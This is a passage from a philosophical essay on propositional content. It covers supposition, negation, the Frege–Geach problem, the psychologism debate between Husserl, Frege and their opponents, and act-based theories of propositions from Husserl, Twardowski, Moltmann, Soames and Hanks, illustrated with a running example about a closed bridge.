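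Frege then applies the point to denial, arguing that we do not need to treat it as a second way of judging, opposite to affirming, as many philosophers had. His example is an argument like this: if the accused was not in Berlin at the time, he did not commit the murder; he was not in Berlin; so he did not commit it. Somebody who accepts the conditional does not thereby deny that the accused was in Berlin, so the "not" in the "if" clause must belong to the clause's content. It must also belong to the content when the same clause appears alone as a premise, or the argument equivocates. Once negation is part of the content, judging that something is not so achieves the same thing as denying that it is so.

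On this view, Carla performs the same act as Ann, judging, but she judges that the bridge is not closed. What Ann judges is part of what Carla judges, which explains how they can contradict each other.

Some later logicians, including Ian Rumfitt in a 2000 article, have defended systems in which rejecting a proposition is a basic act, distinct from accepting its negation. They agree, though, that negation can also occur inside a proposition, as Frege's example requires. In his notes on Meinong, Russell similarly distinguished the "yes" or "no" in a proposition, which distinguishes *p* from not-*p*, from the belief or disbelief that a person adds to it. HeSeparated both from truth and falsehood. He thought that suppositions have only the proposition's "yes" or "no".

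If Frege and Russell are right about negation, Meinong's argument from negative suppositions fails, since supposing that the bridge is not closed may just be having a negative proposition in mind. But their view strengthens the case for a content that judging and supposing share. Meinong treated affirming and denying as something the thinker does whenever she judges or supposes, whereas on Frege's account even the difference between affirmative and negative belongs to what she thinks.

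Frege and Meinong disagree more seriously about proof by contradiction. Frege denied that anybody can infer anything from a false thought, though he allowed that a false thought can be part of a true one, from which we can infer things. On his account, the mathematician asserts each step of her proof as a true conditional, such as "if *n* is the largest whole number, then *n* + 1 is larger than *n*". Meinong thought that people do draw conclusions from suppositions, and that these conclusions are themselves suppositions until the reasoner returns to what she believes.

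Meinong's description seems closer to how people give such proofs. Systems of natural deduction, which Gerhard Gentzen and Stanisław Jaśkowski published in 1934, also allow a proof to start from a supposition and discharge it later. But Frege's conditionals can generally replace such suppositions. On either account, the proof contains the content that there is a largest whole number, though the mathematician does not judge it to be true, so the argument about content does not depend on which account is right.

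Peter Geach revived the point in "Assertion" (1965) and named it after Frege. A proposition can occur in reasoning asserted or unasserted, and we can still recognise it as the same proposition. Geach used this against philosophers who had explained the meaning of a word by what speakers do when they use it. Some had said that to call something bad is to condemn it. But someone might argue that if tormenting the cat is bad, then getting your little brother to torment it is bad. She then adds that tormenting the cat is bad, and concludes that getting your little brother to do it is bad. She condemns nothing when she states the conditional. If "bad" got its meaning from the act of condemning, it would mean something different in the conditional, or nothing at all, and her argument would not be valid.

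Philosophers now call this the Frege–Geach problem. It shows that those who think moral judgments express attitudes must explain conditionals, but it has not refuted their view. Defenders such as Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard have tried to give this explanation in terms of how attitudes fit together. Similarly, someone who thinks that judging is part of what Ann judges has to explain what the words "the bridge is closed" contribute when they come after "if".

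### Is supposing more than having a proposition in mind?

Russell replied to Meinong in 1904 that to suppose a proposition is simply to have it presented to the mind. Bayne reports that Russell saw no good reason to distinguish the two. At that time Russell thought of propositions as entities that a mind can have before it, just as it can have a colour before it. Linsky explains that, for Russell, a person has the same relation to a proposition she assumes as she has to its constituents. So Ben supposes that the bridge is closed just by having that proposition before his mind. Ann has the same proposition before her mind and also believes it.

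Russell's account is simpler than Meinong's theory, but it doesn't fit Ben very well. When he has finished his calculation, he may ask whether it was sensible to suppose that the bridge is closed. He still has the proposition in mind, but he is no longer supposing it. Ann also has it in mind when she sees the barrier, and it would be odd to say that she supposes it as well as judging it. Russell's account seems to leave out that Ben adopts the proposition for a purpose. He reasons as though it were true, and stops when he has his answer.

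Smith notes that Russell admitted in 1910 that he had been wrong to treat assumptions as mere presentations, and that in 1913 he wrote that there was "certainly an affinity" between Meinong's assuming and what he himself called understanding a proposition. By then Russell had also given up the view that judging relates a person to a single proposition. If there is no single proposition for Ben to have before his mind, his supposing cannot consist in being presented with one, so this change alone meant that Russell needed another account of supposing.

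C. D. Broad reviewed the second edition of *On Assumptions* in his 1913 *Critical Notice of A. Meinong, Über Annahmen (Leipzig, 1910)*. He began by calling the book "extraordinarily able and important" and summarised its thesis as Meinong would have wished. But according to Bayne, Broad then charged that Meinong had confused supposing a proposition with entertaining it. Bayne suggests that Russell may have had something like Broad's notion of entertaining in mind when he began to write about understanding a proposition.

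Entertaining a proposition means having it in mind and understanding it, which does not itself involve taking a stand on whether it is true. A person can do this without supposing it. If Dev hears someone in a café say that the bridge is closed, he understands what she says, but he need not reason from it, pretend that it is true or treat it as a hypothesis. Ben does treat it as a hypothesis. Ann does not suppose that the bridge is closed, but she presumably entertains the proposition, since she could hardly judge something without understanding it.

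Meinong's examples seem to include both adopting a proposition for the time being and entertaining one. The geometer with her triangle and the children playing a game do the first. But Meinong also said that we have to suppose what a philosopher claims in order to understand it, and that understanding any sentence involves supposing. These look like cases of entertaining, as does judging that A or B, since someone who judges this need not reason from A or from B.

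It is less certain that this was a confusion, because Meinong may have been using one word for a wide class of acts that all lack conviction. Mixing the two kinds would still matter, since evidence about one would not be evidence about the other. For example, the fact that children pretend does not show that hearing a sentence involves the same kind of act. Meinong later drew a similar distinction himself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in 1917 he followed a suggestion his student Ernst Mally had made in 1912 and separated suppositions that are like pretending to judge from "shadowy" ones, in which someone merely entertains an objective.

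Even so, neither kind in this division quite fits Ben. He does more than entertain the bridge's being closed, and it is not obvious that he pretends to judge that it is. The mathematician who supposes that there is a largest whole number is trying to refute that claim, not pretending to believe it. Supposing for the sake of argument seems to have its own rules for what one may infer from a supposition and when one has to give it up.

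### What follows about content

The inference argument does not depend on how this dispute ends. While Ben considers the conditional, he may suppose that the bridge is closed or merely entertain it, but he judges that it is closed only later. Either way, the argument shows that the content is separate from its force.

This does not show that content is non-psychical. A pianist can play the same tune loudly or softly, so loudness is not part of the tune, but it does not follow that the tune is something other than sound. Likewise, the content that Ben first supposes and then judges might be something mental to which he takes different attitudes.

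Twardowski could say that each of Ben's acts has a content as one part, and that his conviction, when he has it, belongs to another part. The content of his supposition and the content of his later judgment are two items in his mind, but they are exactly alike, and that seems to be enough for validity. When someone writes Ben's argument down, the words "the bridge is closed" appear twice on the page, and the argument is valid because the two sets of ink marks mean the same. A defender of non-psychical propositions will say that there is then one thing that both mean. But this raises the same question as the sharing argument, whether exact likeness requires a further thing that is shared, and nothing about inference settles it.

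The inference argument proves less than the sharing argument in one respect. Ben's reasoning takes place in a single mind, so the one thing he first supposes and then judges could be an inner sentence or image that lasts from one premise to the next, even if nobody else could have it. The sharing argument rules this out, because Dev cannot have an item that exists only in Ben's mind. Anyone who uses the inference argument to show that contents are distinct from all the events and images in particular minds therefore has to add that different people can accept the same argument.

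Meinong did not at first infer from supposition that objectives are independent of the mind. According to Linsky, Russell wrote in his notes on the 1902 edition that Meinong held that the objective of a false judgment is "merely immanent", that suppositions have only immanent objectives, and that judgment has a kind of priority over its objective. Russell marked the remark about false judgments as a mistake. In his review, Russell read Meinong as holding that the objective of every judgment is immanent. This goes further than his notes on the page he cites for it, which mention only suppositions.

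The inference argument makes the 1902 position hard to defend. If Ben's supposition has an objective that is only in his mind, while his true judgment a minute later has one that is not, then he has not judged what he supposed, and his argument equivocates. The content must be the same sort of thing when he supposes it as when he judges it truly, so it is mental in both cases or in neither. Meinong could avoid this by giving all objectives the same status, but he would then have to say what status they have when they are not facts.

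The argument also does not establish that judging is a relation to a single entity. On Russell's 1910 view, supposing and judging are both relations between a mind and several things. When Ben supposes that the bridge is closed and then judges that it is, his mind has first the supposing relation and then the judging relation to the bridge and to being closed. Ben's argument can avoid equivocation without a further object, the proposition, that combines these things, as long as they enter both relations in the same way.

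Opponents of non-psychical content can also use the distinction between supposing and entertaining. If people entertain the same thing whenever they judge it, suppose it or ask whether it is so, then the common content could be a type of entertaining that they all do. Ann and Ben would both entertain the bridge's being closed, but only Ann would do so with conviction. Some philosophers who explain contents through acts deny that the basic act is neutral. They think that it already commits the thinker, and that "if" cancels the commitment. They then have to explain how a cancelled commitment in one premise can match a real commitment in the other.

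## Psychologism and the arguments against it

When Ben concludes that the bus is late, a psychologist can study what goes on in his mind, and a logician can check whether his conclusion follows. Many nineteenth-century philosophers thought that the laws of logic describe how people think, and so that the logician's question also belongs to psychology. Frege and Husserl attacked this view as "psychologism", and readers have often concluded from their attacks that what a person judges cannot be mental. But the laws of logic might not be psychological even if the judgments they apply to exist only in people's minds.

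### The case for psychologism

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychologism* (2007), John Stuart Mill wrote in 1865 that logic, so far as it is a science, is "a part, or branch, of Psychology" and borrows all its theoretical grounds from psychology. In his *System of Logic* (1843), he had traced the law of non-contradiction, that a proposition and its negation are never both true, to the experience that belief and disbelief are mutually exclusive mental states. But in the same book he insisted that propositions are about things, not our ideas of them, and that a good inference leads to a true conclusion because of how things are. David Godden, a recent interpreter, calls Mill's position "fractured".

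Theodor Lipps gave a better argument in an 1880 article, which Husserl (1900) quotes in *Logical Investigations*. Lipps began with the truism that people think correctly when they think of things as they are. But he argued that nobody can compare her thought of a thing with the thing itself, apart from any way of thinking of it. She can only compare what she thinks under the influence of custom, tradition or inclination with what she would think if only the nature of thinking guided her. Lipps concluded that the rules for correct thinking are the natural laws of thinking, so logic is "a physics of thinking or it is nothing at all".

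Kant and others had objected that psychology studies how people do think, and logic how they ought to think. Lipps replied that to ask what someone ought to do is to ask what will achieve her aim, which depends on causes and effects. Husserl thought the psychologistic side had won this exchange. He also rejected the objection that, because every science already relies on logic, psychology cannot support logic. A psychologist has to reason in accordance with logical laws, but she need not use them as premises, just as an artist can make beautiful things without knowing aesthetics.

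Christoph Sigwart called it a fiction that a judgment could be true without some mind thinking it. Husserl objected that the law of gravitation was true before anyone discovered it. In a later edition of his *Logic*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Sigwart answered that the planets moved as the law describes before Newton, but that no true statement about their movements existed yet. He held that only opinions and assertions are true or false, and that they need someone to hold or make them. In his view, once Newton had stated the law, it was true of the past as well.

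Benno Erdmann agreed that we cannot think in violation of the laws of logic. But he pointed out that we know only our own thinking, and know it only from experience. He added that human thinking developed out of simpler forms and might develop further. He concluded that the laws have only a "hypothetical" necessity, meaning that they are necessary for minds like ours as long as those minds stay as they are. Erdmann saw no reason to expect a change and claimed only that it was possible.

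### Laws and contents

These philosophers held two kinds of psychologism. Seron's *The Ideality of Logic* defines logical psychologism as the view that the theory on which logic rests must be empirical psychology. Lipps and Erdmann held this view, which is psychologism about laws. Psychologism about contents is the view that what people judge is a mental event, or a part or product of one. Sigwart's reply about Newton is an example of the second kind, because it concerns what there is to be true or false rather than why the laws of logic hold.

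Defenders of psychologism commonly argued that logic is the theory of judgments, concepts and inferences, and that these are all mental. Since psychology studies everything mental, they concluded that logic is part of psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this argument to Sigwart and to Wilhelm Jerusalem.

The conclusion does not follow even if judgments are mental. Written sentences are made of ink, but nobody can learn from the chemistry of ink which sentences contradict each other. Someone could similarly hold that the contents of Ann's and Carla's judgments exist in their minds, and that these contents cannot both be true because the bridge cannot be both closed and not closed. This person would accept psychologism about contents but reject it about the laws of logic. Mill came close to this position when he wrote that the truth of a judgment depends on the state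 of affairs it represents, and that a logician trying to identify valid inferences must therefore look to the objects.

### Being true and being taken to be true

Frege made his main attack on psychologism in the foreword to *The Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893). He observed that "law" can mean a statement of what happens or a rule about what people ought to do, and that talk of "laws of thought" encourages people to confuse the two. On his view, the laws of logic state what is so, as the laws of geometry and physics do, which is why we ought to think in accordance with them. A psychological law, by contrast, states when people take something to be true.

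Suppose psychologists discover that people who see a barrier across a road nearly always believe that the road is closed. Ann sees a barrier in front of a bridge and believes that the bridge is closed. Her belief fits this law even if workmen left the barrier there by mistake and the bridge is open. Similarly, suppose Ben accepts that if the bridge is closed, the bus is late. He then learns that the bus is late and infers that the bridge is closed. If everybody reasoned this way, it would be a law of human thinking, but the inference would still be invalid, because the bus may be late for some other reason.

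Frege's distinction is a serious problem for Erdmann, who defined objective truth as general agreement among those who judge. Husserl added that this definition leads to a regress. To know that a judgment is true, we would have to know that everyone agrees with it. But the claim that everyone agrees is itself a judgment, and it would be true only if everyone agreed with it too.

Lipps can reply more easily, because he never said that whatever people infer is valid. He can say that anyone who reasons backwards from the late bus to the closed bridge does so through haste or habit, and that valid inferences are the ones people would make if nothing disturbed them. But he then has to say what counts as a disturbance. If it is anything that leads people to reason invalidly, he needs logic to identify the natural laws of thinking, and cannot derive logic from them. If he defines it psychologically,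 for example as tiredness or strong emotion, calm and rested people might still reason invalidly, and Husserl asks what proof there is that they would not.

Frege also imagined meeting beings whose laws of thought contradict ours. Erdmann would have to say that their laws hold for them and ours for us, whereas Frege said that we should regard them as mad. This alone is a weak argument. Erdmann could answer that in calling them mad we only apply our own standard, and Frege admitted that nobody can justify the most basic logical laws by appeal to further ones. He insisted only that "our nature forces us to accept this law" explains why we accept the law and gives no reason to think it true. Erdmann might reply that there is no better reason. Frege distinguished why we accept a law from whether it is true, two questions that Erdmann had treated as one, but this distinction does not prove to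 a determined opponent that truth is independent of every mind.

### Three unwelcome consequences

In the *Prolegomena*, the first volume of *Logical Investigations*, Husserl argues that if the laws of logic were psychological, they would be vague and merely probable, and they would imply that minds exist. He thinks the laws of logic have none of these features.

The argument from vagueness relies on the state of psychology in 1900. The best-known psychological laws of the time, such as those about how one idea calls up another, were rough generalisations. But it is exactly true that if all A's are B's and all B's are C's, then all A's are C's. Moritz Schlick argued in 1910 that some psychological laws must be exact, because inferences are psychological processes and some of them follow exact rules. Jerrold Katz made a similar point in 1981. Laws about ideal thinking need not be vague either.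 Physicists state exact laws for planes without friction, and a psychologist could try to state exact laws for a thinker with perfect memory and attention. Husserl admitted that natural scientists idealise in this way. So vagueness is a weak objection, though anyone who appeals to an ideal thinker still has to say, like Lipps, what makes the thinking ideal.

In his second objection, Husserl grants that there may be exact laws of nature, but says we know even these only by observation. Countless formulas besides Newton's would fit the observed movements of the planets within the limits of measurement. An astronomer can therefore claim only that Newton's law is probable, whereas everyone takes it as certain that Ann and Carla are not both right.

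Gerardus Heymans, a Dutch psychologist and philosopher, accepted the consequence. He wrote that for the moment we can say only that probably all human beings reject contradictions, and that we are so confident of this because we test it every hour of our lives. But that is a claim about what people reject, and Frege would ask whether they are right to reject them. Later logic gives psychologism a better reply to Husserl. Some logicians have built systems in which a contradiction can be true without everything else following from it, so the law of non-contradiction may be less certain than Husserl supposed. However, a law can be uncertain without being psychological, just as a mathematician can be unsure whether a conjecture about prime numbers is true without suspecting that it is about minds.

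Husserl's confidence rested on what he called insight, or inner evidence, the experience of seeing that something must be so. Wilhelm Wundt and Schlick objected that this experience is mental, so Husserl had fallen back into psychologism. They confused how someone recognises a truth with what the truth is about. Ann uses her eyes to find out about the barrier, but that doesn't make what she finds out a fact about her eyes. Still, Husserl acknowledged that he had nothing to offer those who lacked the insight, writing "I can compel nobody to see what I see".

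His third objection is that no logical law implies that anyone thinks. For example, one law is that if P is true, and Q is true whenever P is, then Q is true. Nobody can deduce from this that people exist. Somebody has to exist to state the law, but the same is true of any statement about rocks.

This is right about the rule, but psychological laws need not imply that there are minds either. "Anyone who is in pain tries to avoid its cause" could hold in a world where nobody is ever in pain. Husserl himself writes later in the same book that the exact laws of mental processes, if we knew them, would hold even if there were no such processes, just as the law of gravitation would hold if there were no masses. That leaves him with the weaker point that logical laws do not mention minds.

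Jack Meiland has answered this point on Erdmann's behalf by comparing the laws of logic to the laws of planetary motion, which are true because of gravity but do not mention it. The laws of logic might likewise be true because of how our minds work, without being about our minds. But while the planets would move differently if gravity worked differently, it is hard to believe that the bridge could be both closed and not closed if our minds worked differently. Erdmann, as Meiland defends him, should therefore say only that the law would no longer be true for us, which introduces relativism.

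### The charge of relativism

Husserl thought that every form of psychologism leads to the view that truth is relative to a species. Rosado Haddock, in *The Structure of Husserl's Prolegomena*, regards Husserl's six arguments against this view as the core of the refutation of psychologism.

One argument against psychologism is a dilemma. Suppose some creatures tell us that the bridge is closed and also not closed. If they mean what we mean by "not" and "true", they are wrong. If they mean something else, they may be right, but they are not disagreeing with us. Husserl allows that they might simply have contradictory beliefs, which he finds unremarkable because people have them too.

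In another argument he imagines a species whose members cannot help denying that they exist. On the relativist's account, it would be true for them that they do not exist. But on that account, whatever is true for them is true because of how they are made, and they must exist to be made in any way.

Husserl's critics replied that he had assumed what he needed to prove. Paul Natorp suggested in a 1901 review that relativism refutes itself only for those who already accept that truth is objective, which is what the sceptic denies. Dagfinn Føllesdal made the same criticism in 1958. Meiland proposed that a relativist should talk only about truth for humans or truth for some other species, and not about truth simply. The same proposition could then be true for humans and false for another species without contradiction, just as a bridge can be on Ann's left and Carla's right. Husserl calls this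 use of "true for" absurd, but he mostly relies on his readers to see that it is.

When Meiland's relativist says that a proposition is true for humans, we can ask whether that claim is simply true or true only for some species. If it is simply true, not all truth is relative. She can consistently answer that it is true only for some species, but then she has told us how things are for those species and given everyone else no reason to agree.

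In 1905 Jerusalem instead denied that two very differently constituted species could judge the same thing. He said that the act and the content of a judgment interpenetrate, so any change in the act changes the content. This avoids the contradiction but leaves little of the relativism, because no single proposition is then true for us and false for them. The principle is also too strong. Ann's act of judging surely differs in some way from Dev's, so it implies that they do not judge the same thing either.

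Erdmann held that the laws of logic set the limits of what we can think, but that there might be other laws. It is unclear how we could think of that possibility if he was right about the limits. In 1978 Remmel Nunn tried to resolve this difficulty with the example of a computer designed with a mistaken rule. The computer cannot detect the mistake because it uses the same rule to check for errors, yet other computers can follow different rules. We might be in the same position. The example shows how a mind could be limited to one logic when others are possible. But when we describe the example we call the rule a mistake, and Frege could use the same example to show that a mind might be unable to escape a false logic.

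The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many recent writers find Frege's and Husserl's arguments question-begging. At the time, Frege's arguments attracted little attention in Germany, but philosophers there debated Husserl's for two decades. Kusch, in a sociological history of the dispute, argues that a power struggle between experimental psychologists and "pure" philosophers helped determine which arguments succeeded. If he is right, this explains why people took the arguments to be sound, but Frege would have agreed that it does not settle whether they are.

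### An act and what it is an act of judging

Husserl blamed much of the confusion on the double use of "judgment", for an act and for what is judged. A psychologist may be able to find out what causes someone to judge that 2 × 2 = 4, but it makes no sense to look for the causes of what she judges. The argument that logic is part of psychology because it studies judgments, and judgments are mental, depends on using the word in both senses. The judgments that are mental are acts, but logic studies what people judge. Husserl pointed out that one could argue in the same way that arithmetic belongs to psychology, because counting and adding are mental activities.

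Mill treats the law of non-contradiction as a generalisation about which beliefs can occur together, which makes it a different law from the logician's. Ann believes that the bridge is closed and Carla disbelieves it, and these two mental states can coexist because they are in different people. So Mill has to restrict his generalisation to a single mind. Even then, people often hold contradictory beliefs without noticing. Husserl asks about hypnosis and delirium, and mentions that Hegel rejected the law altogether. If Mill restricts the generalisation further, to normal people in a normal state who are paying attention, he might arrive at something true. The logician's law concerns whether Ann and Carla can both be right, and it applies to them without any restrictions.

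Heymans compared the rules of inference to chemical formulas. Just as hydrogen and oxygen combine to form water, he thought, two premises combine in a person's mind to produce a conclusion. Husserl replied that bad arguments produce conclusions too. Someone may reason that no cyclist is a member and no member is a driver, so no cyclist is a driver. If rules of inference were like chemical formulas, this inference would deserve one as much as any valid inference does. Heymans answered that people who commit fallacies have misunderstood a premise or not grasped it clearly, and that they reason correctly from what they take it to mean. Meiland defends Erdmann in a similar way, suggesting that Hegel could say the law of non-contradiction is false, but that perhaps neither he nor anyone else could think it.

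These replies make it hard to find a case of someone who really thinks illogically, but Husserl's best argument does not need one. He imagines a person who always thinks exactly as logic requires. Causal laws would explain why she does, but those laws would not be the laws of logic. He compares her to a calculating machine. Mechanical laws explain why the machine produces certain figures, while the laws of arithmetic determine whether those figures are correct. Unlike the argument from relativism, this argument does not depend on any controversial view of truth. It requires only that we can ask both why a thinker reached her conclusion and whether it follows.

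### What this shows about contents

What Ann judges could still be mental, even though the laws that determine which contents can be true together are not laws of psychology. Similarly, the figures the machine displays are physical, but the laws that make them right or wrong are not laws of mechanics.

Husserl would reply that arithmetic is about numbers, and that the figures are right or wrong only because they stand for numbers. Similarly, he might say, a mental item is true or false only because it has a proposition as its meaning. Someone who thinks that contents are mental will deny this. She can say that Ann's state of mind represents the bridge as closed, and is true if the bridge is closed, without standing for anything further. She then has to explain how a state of mind can represent things in one way and not another. This is difficult, but the arguments about logical laws don't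 show that it is impossible.

Husserl himself states the law of non-contradiction in a form that she can accept. Two opposed acts of belief are never both correct, he writes, whether they belong to one person or several and whether or not they occur at the same time. This version is about mental acts, but it is as exact as any other, has no exceptions, and does not imply that anybody has ever believed anything. Sigwart could accept it and still maintain that there were no truths about gravity until somebody thought of some. Refuting him requires a different argument, such as Bolzano's about the blossoms that nobody counted.

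Schlick held a mental view of contents of roughly this kind. He thought that we arrive at a logical proposition by ignoring who made a judgment and when, but that we cannot ignore that it is a judgment. In his view, if we took away everything psychological, only the fact that makes the judgment true would remain. Husserl's distinction between act and content supports the distinctness claim, since Ann's judging, unlike what she judged, happened at noon and had causes. But it does not refute Schlick, because he denies the independence claim, which the distinction does not establish.

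The arguments do rule out some mental theories of content. A theory fails if it implies that the content of Ann's judgment is true whenever people accept it, or that one judgment follows from another whenever people tend to infer it, because being right would then be the same as being thought right. A theory on which contents are types of mental act can avoid this mistake, as long as the correctness of an act of a given type depends on the state of the bridge and not on the opinion of those who perform it. Husserl, who firmly rejected psychologism about laws, took contents to be ideal kinds whose instances are particular acts of thinking.

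## Contents as types or products of mental acts

Several philosophers think we can explain what Ann judges by starting from mental acts like hers. They agree that what she judges is distinct from her act of judging at noon. Similarly, different couples can dance the same waltz, although a waltz is only a way of dancing. If these philosophers are right, nobody has to explain how Ann makes contact with a thought outside space and time. Moltmann and Textor, in *Introduction to Act-Based Conceptions of Propositions*, treat the underlying issue as whether to explain judgments in terms of propositions or propositions in terms of judgments. Ben is the hard case for anyone who starts with judgments, because he has the same content in mind as Ann but judges nothing.

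### Husserl's species

In the second volume of the *Logical Investigations*, from 1901, Husserl compares a meaning to a colour. Each of several slips of red paper has its own redness, and each of these is an instance of one colour, red, which is not itself in any of the slips. Similarly, Ann's judging and Dev's judging each have their own feature that directs them at the bridge as being closed. The content of both judgings is the kind, or "species", that these two features belong to.

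Other differences between Ann's and Dev's acts don't matter. Husserl points out that people who hear the name "Bismarck" may picture him in a felt hat, in a cuirassier's uniform, or not at all, and still understand the name the same way. He also warns against identifying the species with some constant ingredient of everyone's thinking. Any such ingredient would exist once in Ann and once in Dev, whereas "multiplication of persons and acts does not multiply propositional meanings".

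On this view it is the species that is true or false. A kind can share some properties with its members, though it often lacks others. A waltz is in triple time, and so is every proper performance of it, but the species *tiger* has no stripes. Husserl says that being true or false belongs primarily to meanings, and he does not try to derive the truth of the species from the correctness of the acts.

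When Ann judges, she is thinking about the bridge, not about a species. According to Husserl, she can think about the species only by reflecting on what she has judged. He gives the example of someone who wonders whether S is P, notices that something impossible would follow "from this proposition", and gives the proposition up. By "this proposition" she must mean the species, which she can return to at each step, rather than the passing thought in which the question first occurred to her. In the ordinary case, then, Ann's act is an instance of its content, as the slip is an instance of red. Her judging is not a relation to a content she has before her mind, so Husserl can do without Frege's comparison with grasping a pencil.

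Supposition raises the question of which species Husserl means. If the content is a species of judging, Ben's supposing is not an instance of it, and he does not suppose what Ann judges. *Matter and Quality of the Intentional Act* explains that Husserl's fifth investigation distinguishes an act's "matter", its specific content, from its "quality", its general character, such as being a judgment or a wish. Ann's and Ben's acts can have the same matter and different qualities, so the content they share must be a species of matter. Matter and quality are abstract parts of an act, much as colour and shape are abstract parts of a slip of paper, and nobody can perform an act that has matter but no quality.

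Husserl has no difficulty with the blossoms that nobody counted. He says that what he means by a sentence is the same whether or not there are any thinkers, and that countless meanings have never been expressed. When someone forms a new concept, a meaning that had no instances acquires one. So Husserl accepts independence as fully as Bolzano did. But he adds that some meanings can never be expressed, because human powers of thought are limited. A shade of red that nothing has is still a shade of red, since something could have it. Likewise, a meaning too complicated for human beings might be a kind of act that some other mind could perform. But if no possible mind could perform it, it is hard to see why it should count as a kind of act. Delaney (2014), in *Husserl's Dyadic Semantics*, finds an apparent discrepancy in Husserl's work between meanings as independent of acts and meaning as tied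 to acts, which would matter in a case like this.

### Judgments as products

In 1894 Twardowski had placed contents in individual minds, but he later accepted Husserl's objections to psychologism. In "Actions and Products" (1912) he distinguished what someone does from the product that results. Jumping results in a jump, and judging results in a judgment. Some products outlast the action, as a drawing does, but a judgment in this sense does not. Twardowski supported the distinction by pointing out that some words apply to the product but not to the action, or the reverse. A problem may be unsolvable, but the act of posing it can't be. If Ann's judgment was hasty and false, her judging was hasty and the product was false.

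Moltmann's *Propositions, Attitudinal Objects, and the Distinction between Actions and Products* (2013) revives this idea. She calls judgments, beliefs and claims "attitudinal objects". She prefers them to mind-independent propositions partly because, she argues, it is unclear how anyone could have access to such propositions or why they should have truth conditions. In later work she allows that many attitudinal objects are not products of acts. This seems right for beliefs. Ann may go on believing for a week that the bridge is closed, so her belief can last longer than an act of judging.

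In this sense, Ann and Dev each have their own judgment. Moltmann therefore proposes that attitudinal objects "or kinds of them" should replace propositions. Ann and Dev share a kind of judgment, and each has produced an instance of that kind.

The account fits some of what we say about supposing. If the bridge turns out to be open, Ann's judgment was incorrect, but we would not call Ben's supposition incorrect, though it does not match the facts either. Judgments and suppositions are different kinds of product, each with its own force. But when Ann rings, Ben judges what he had supposed, and on this account there is no single product that he first supposed and then judged. Moltmann can answer this because she treats that-clauses as predicates of attitudinal objects. "That the bridge is closed" describes both his supposition and his judgment, as "in triple time" describes two different waltzes.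 It is less clear what the words describe when Ben accepts the conditional about the bus without supposing anything. Presumably they describe a supposition or judgment that he could have made.

Nobody produced a judgment about the number of blossoms on Bolzano's tree either. If only products are true or false, there was no truth about the number, just as Sigwart said there was none about gravity before Newton. Moltmann can avoid this by saying that a kind of judgment with no members was true. But she then needs to explain how a kind can be true when no product of that kind exists.

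### Soames and neutral predication

Taken together, the bridge and the property of being closed do not amount to anything true or false. *Redundancy of the act* separates two questions this raises for anyone who believes that propositions have parts: what unites the parts, and why a structure built from them should represent anything. Frege and the early Russell held that Ann represents the bridge as closed because she is related to a proposition that already represents it that way. Soames reverses this explanation. He holds that Ann represents the bridge as closed by predicating being closed of it, and that the proposition represents the bridge as closed because everyone who performs that act does.

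More exactly, the proposition that the bridge is closed is the *minimal* type of event in which an agent predicates being closed of the bridge. The type is minimal because it specifies nothing else about the event, such as whether the agent believes that the bridge is closed. In every conceivable instance, an agent represents the bridge as closed, and this is the only representational feature that all the instances share. So we can say that the type itself represents the bridge as closed, in a derivative sense. It is true if the bridge is closed and false if it is not.

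Predicating need not be deliberate. Soames thinks that someone who sees the duck-rabbit drawing first as a duck and then as a rabbit predicates a different property of it each time.

The other attitudes build on predication. To entertain the proposition is just to predicate being closed of the bridge. To judge it is to make this predication and endorse it, and to believe it is to judge it or be disposed to. Ann and Dev share a type of event because each produces an instance of it. Ben produces one too, but does not endorse the predication. He also uses the proposition to work out his detour. Entertaining a proposition does not amount to reasoning from it, so Soames needs to say more about supposing.

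Carla has two ways to deny that the bridge is closed. She can form the property of not being closed and predicate it of the bridge, which requires no thoughts about propositions. Or she can predicate being closed of the bridge, notice what she has just done, and think "That's not true", which predicates not being true of a type of event. Soames thinks that many, but not all, of those who can entertain the original proposition can also have this second kind of thought. He explains our knowledge of propositions in the same way. People notice similarities among their own mental events, group these events into types, and so come to think about the types.

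Soames can explain conditionals with little trouble. He says that someone entertains a disjunction by entertaining both its parts and performing a further operation on them, and he could treat "if" similarly. Ben then predicates being closed of the bridge twice, first when he thinks through the conditional and again when he accepts the other premise. These are two instances of one type, and Ben endorses only the second.

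Soames thinks a proposition can exist even if nobody has entertained it. On his view, a type of event exists if it has had an instance or if people have performed the acts that make it up. Suppose people have thought of the bridge and have predicated being closed of other things, but nobody has yet predicated it of the bridge. The proposition that the bridge is closed already exists, just as an unuttered sentence exists if people have used all its words. This view should also cover Bolzano's tree, since people have thought about the tree and about numbers of blossoms.

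But there are countless molecules that nobody has ever thought of. Soames admits that the proposition that a particular one of them is a molecule may not exist. He maintains that it is true even if it doesn't exist, because something can have a property without existing. Socrates, for example, no longer exists, but he is dead and people admire him.

This reply rejects the assumption, common in arguments for independence, that only what exists can be true. It is hard to be comfortable with because Socrates did exist once, which is how people came to admire him, whereas the proposition about the molecule may never exist. Soames says we can also talk about merely possible propositions. A possible event type that is true without existing seems no easier to understand than a Fregean thought, although Soames can at least say what an instance of it would be like. He also suggests that every proposition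 may be one that some conceivable agent could entertain. He asks whether it would be a loss if there were no others, and Bolzano would certainly have thought so.

### Can a neutral act be false?

Peter Hanks agrees that propositions are types of act, but argues that predicating something cannot be neutral. Ghalbi (2023), in *Grasping a Proposition and Cancellation*, sets out his argument in steps. Suppose that Ben predicates being closed of the bridge and the bridge is open:

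1. Ben's act of predicating is false.
2. So it is incorrect.
3. So Ben made a mistake.
4. So he took a position on whether the bridge is closed.
5. So his act was not neutral.

Hanks supports this by comparing predicating to sorting things into groups, which Ghalbi illustrates with pencils. Someone who puts a pencil in the bundle of green pencils is right if the pencil is green and wrong if it isn't. To stay neutral about its colour, she has to leave it out of the bundle, and then she has done nothing that could be right or wrong. Hanks thinks Soames describes something impossible, an act of sorting that puts nothing in any group.

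The weak step is from 2 to 3. An artist illustrating a novel may draw a real bridge with a barrier across it. Her drawing is inaccurate as a picture of the bridge, but she has made no mistake, because she was not trying to show how the bridge is. Someone may put a yellow pencil with the green ones for a moment to see how thick the bundle would be. The pencil is in the wrong bundle, and she knows it. Ben seems to do something like this with the bridge.

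Hanks could answer that the bundle is a bundle of *green* pencils only because people put pencils there when they take them to be green. If everybody put pencils there for no particular reason, no pencil would be in the wrong place. That would show that neutral predication depends on a practice of committed predication, not that it is incoherent. But the dependence might be enough for Hanks, since Soames treats the neutral act as basic and explains judging as that act plus endorsement.

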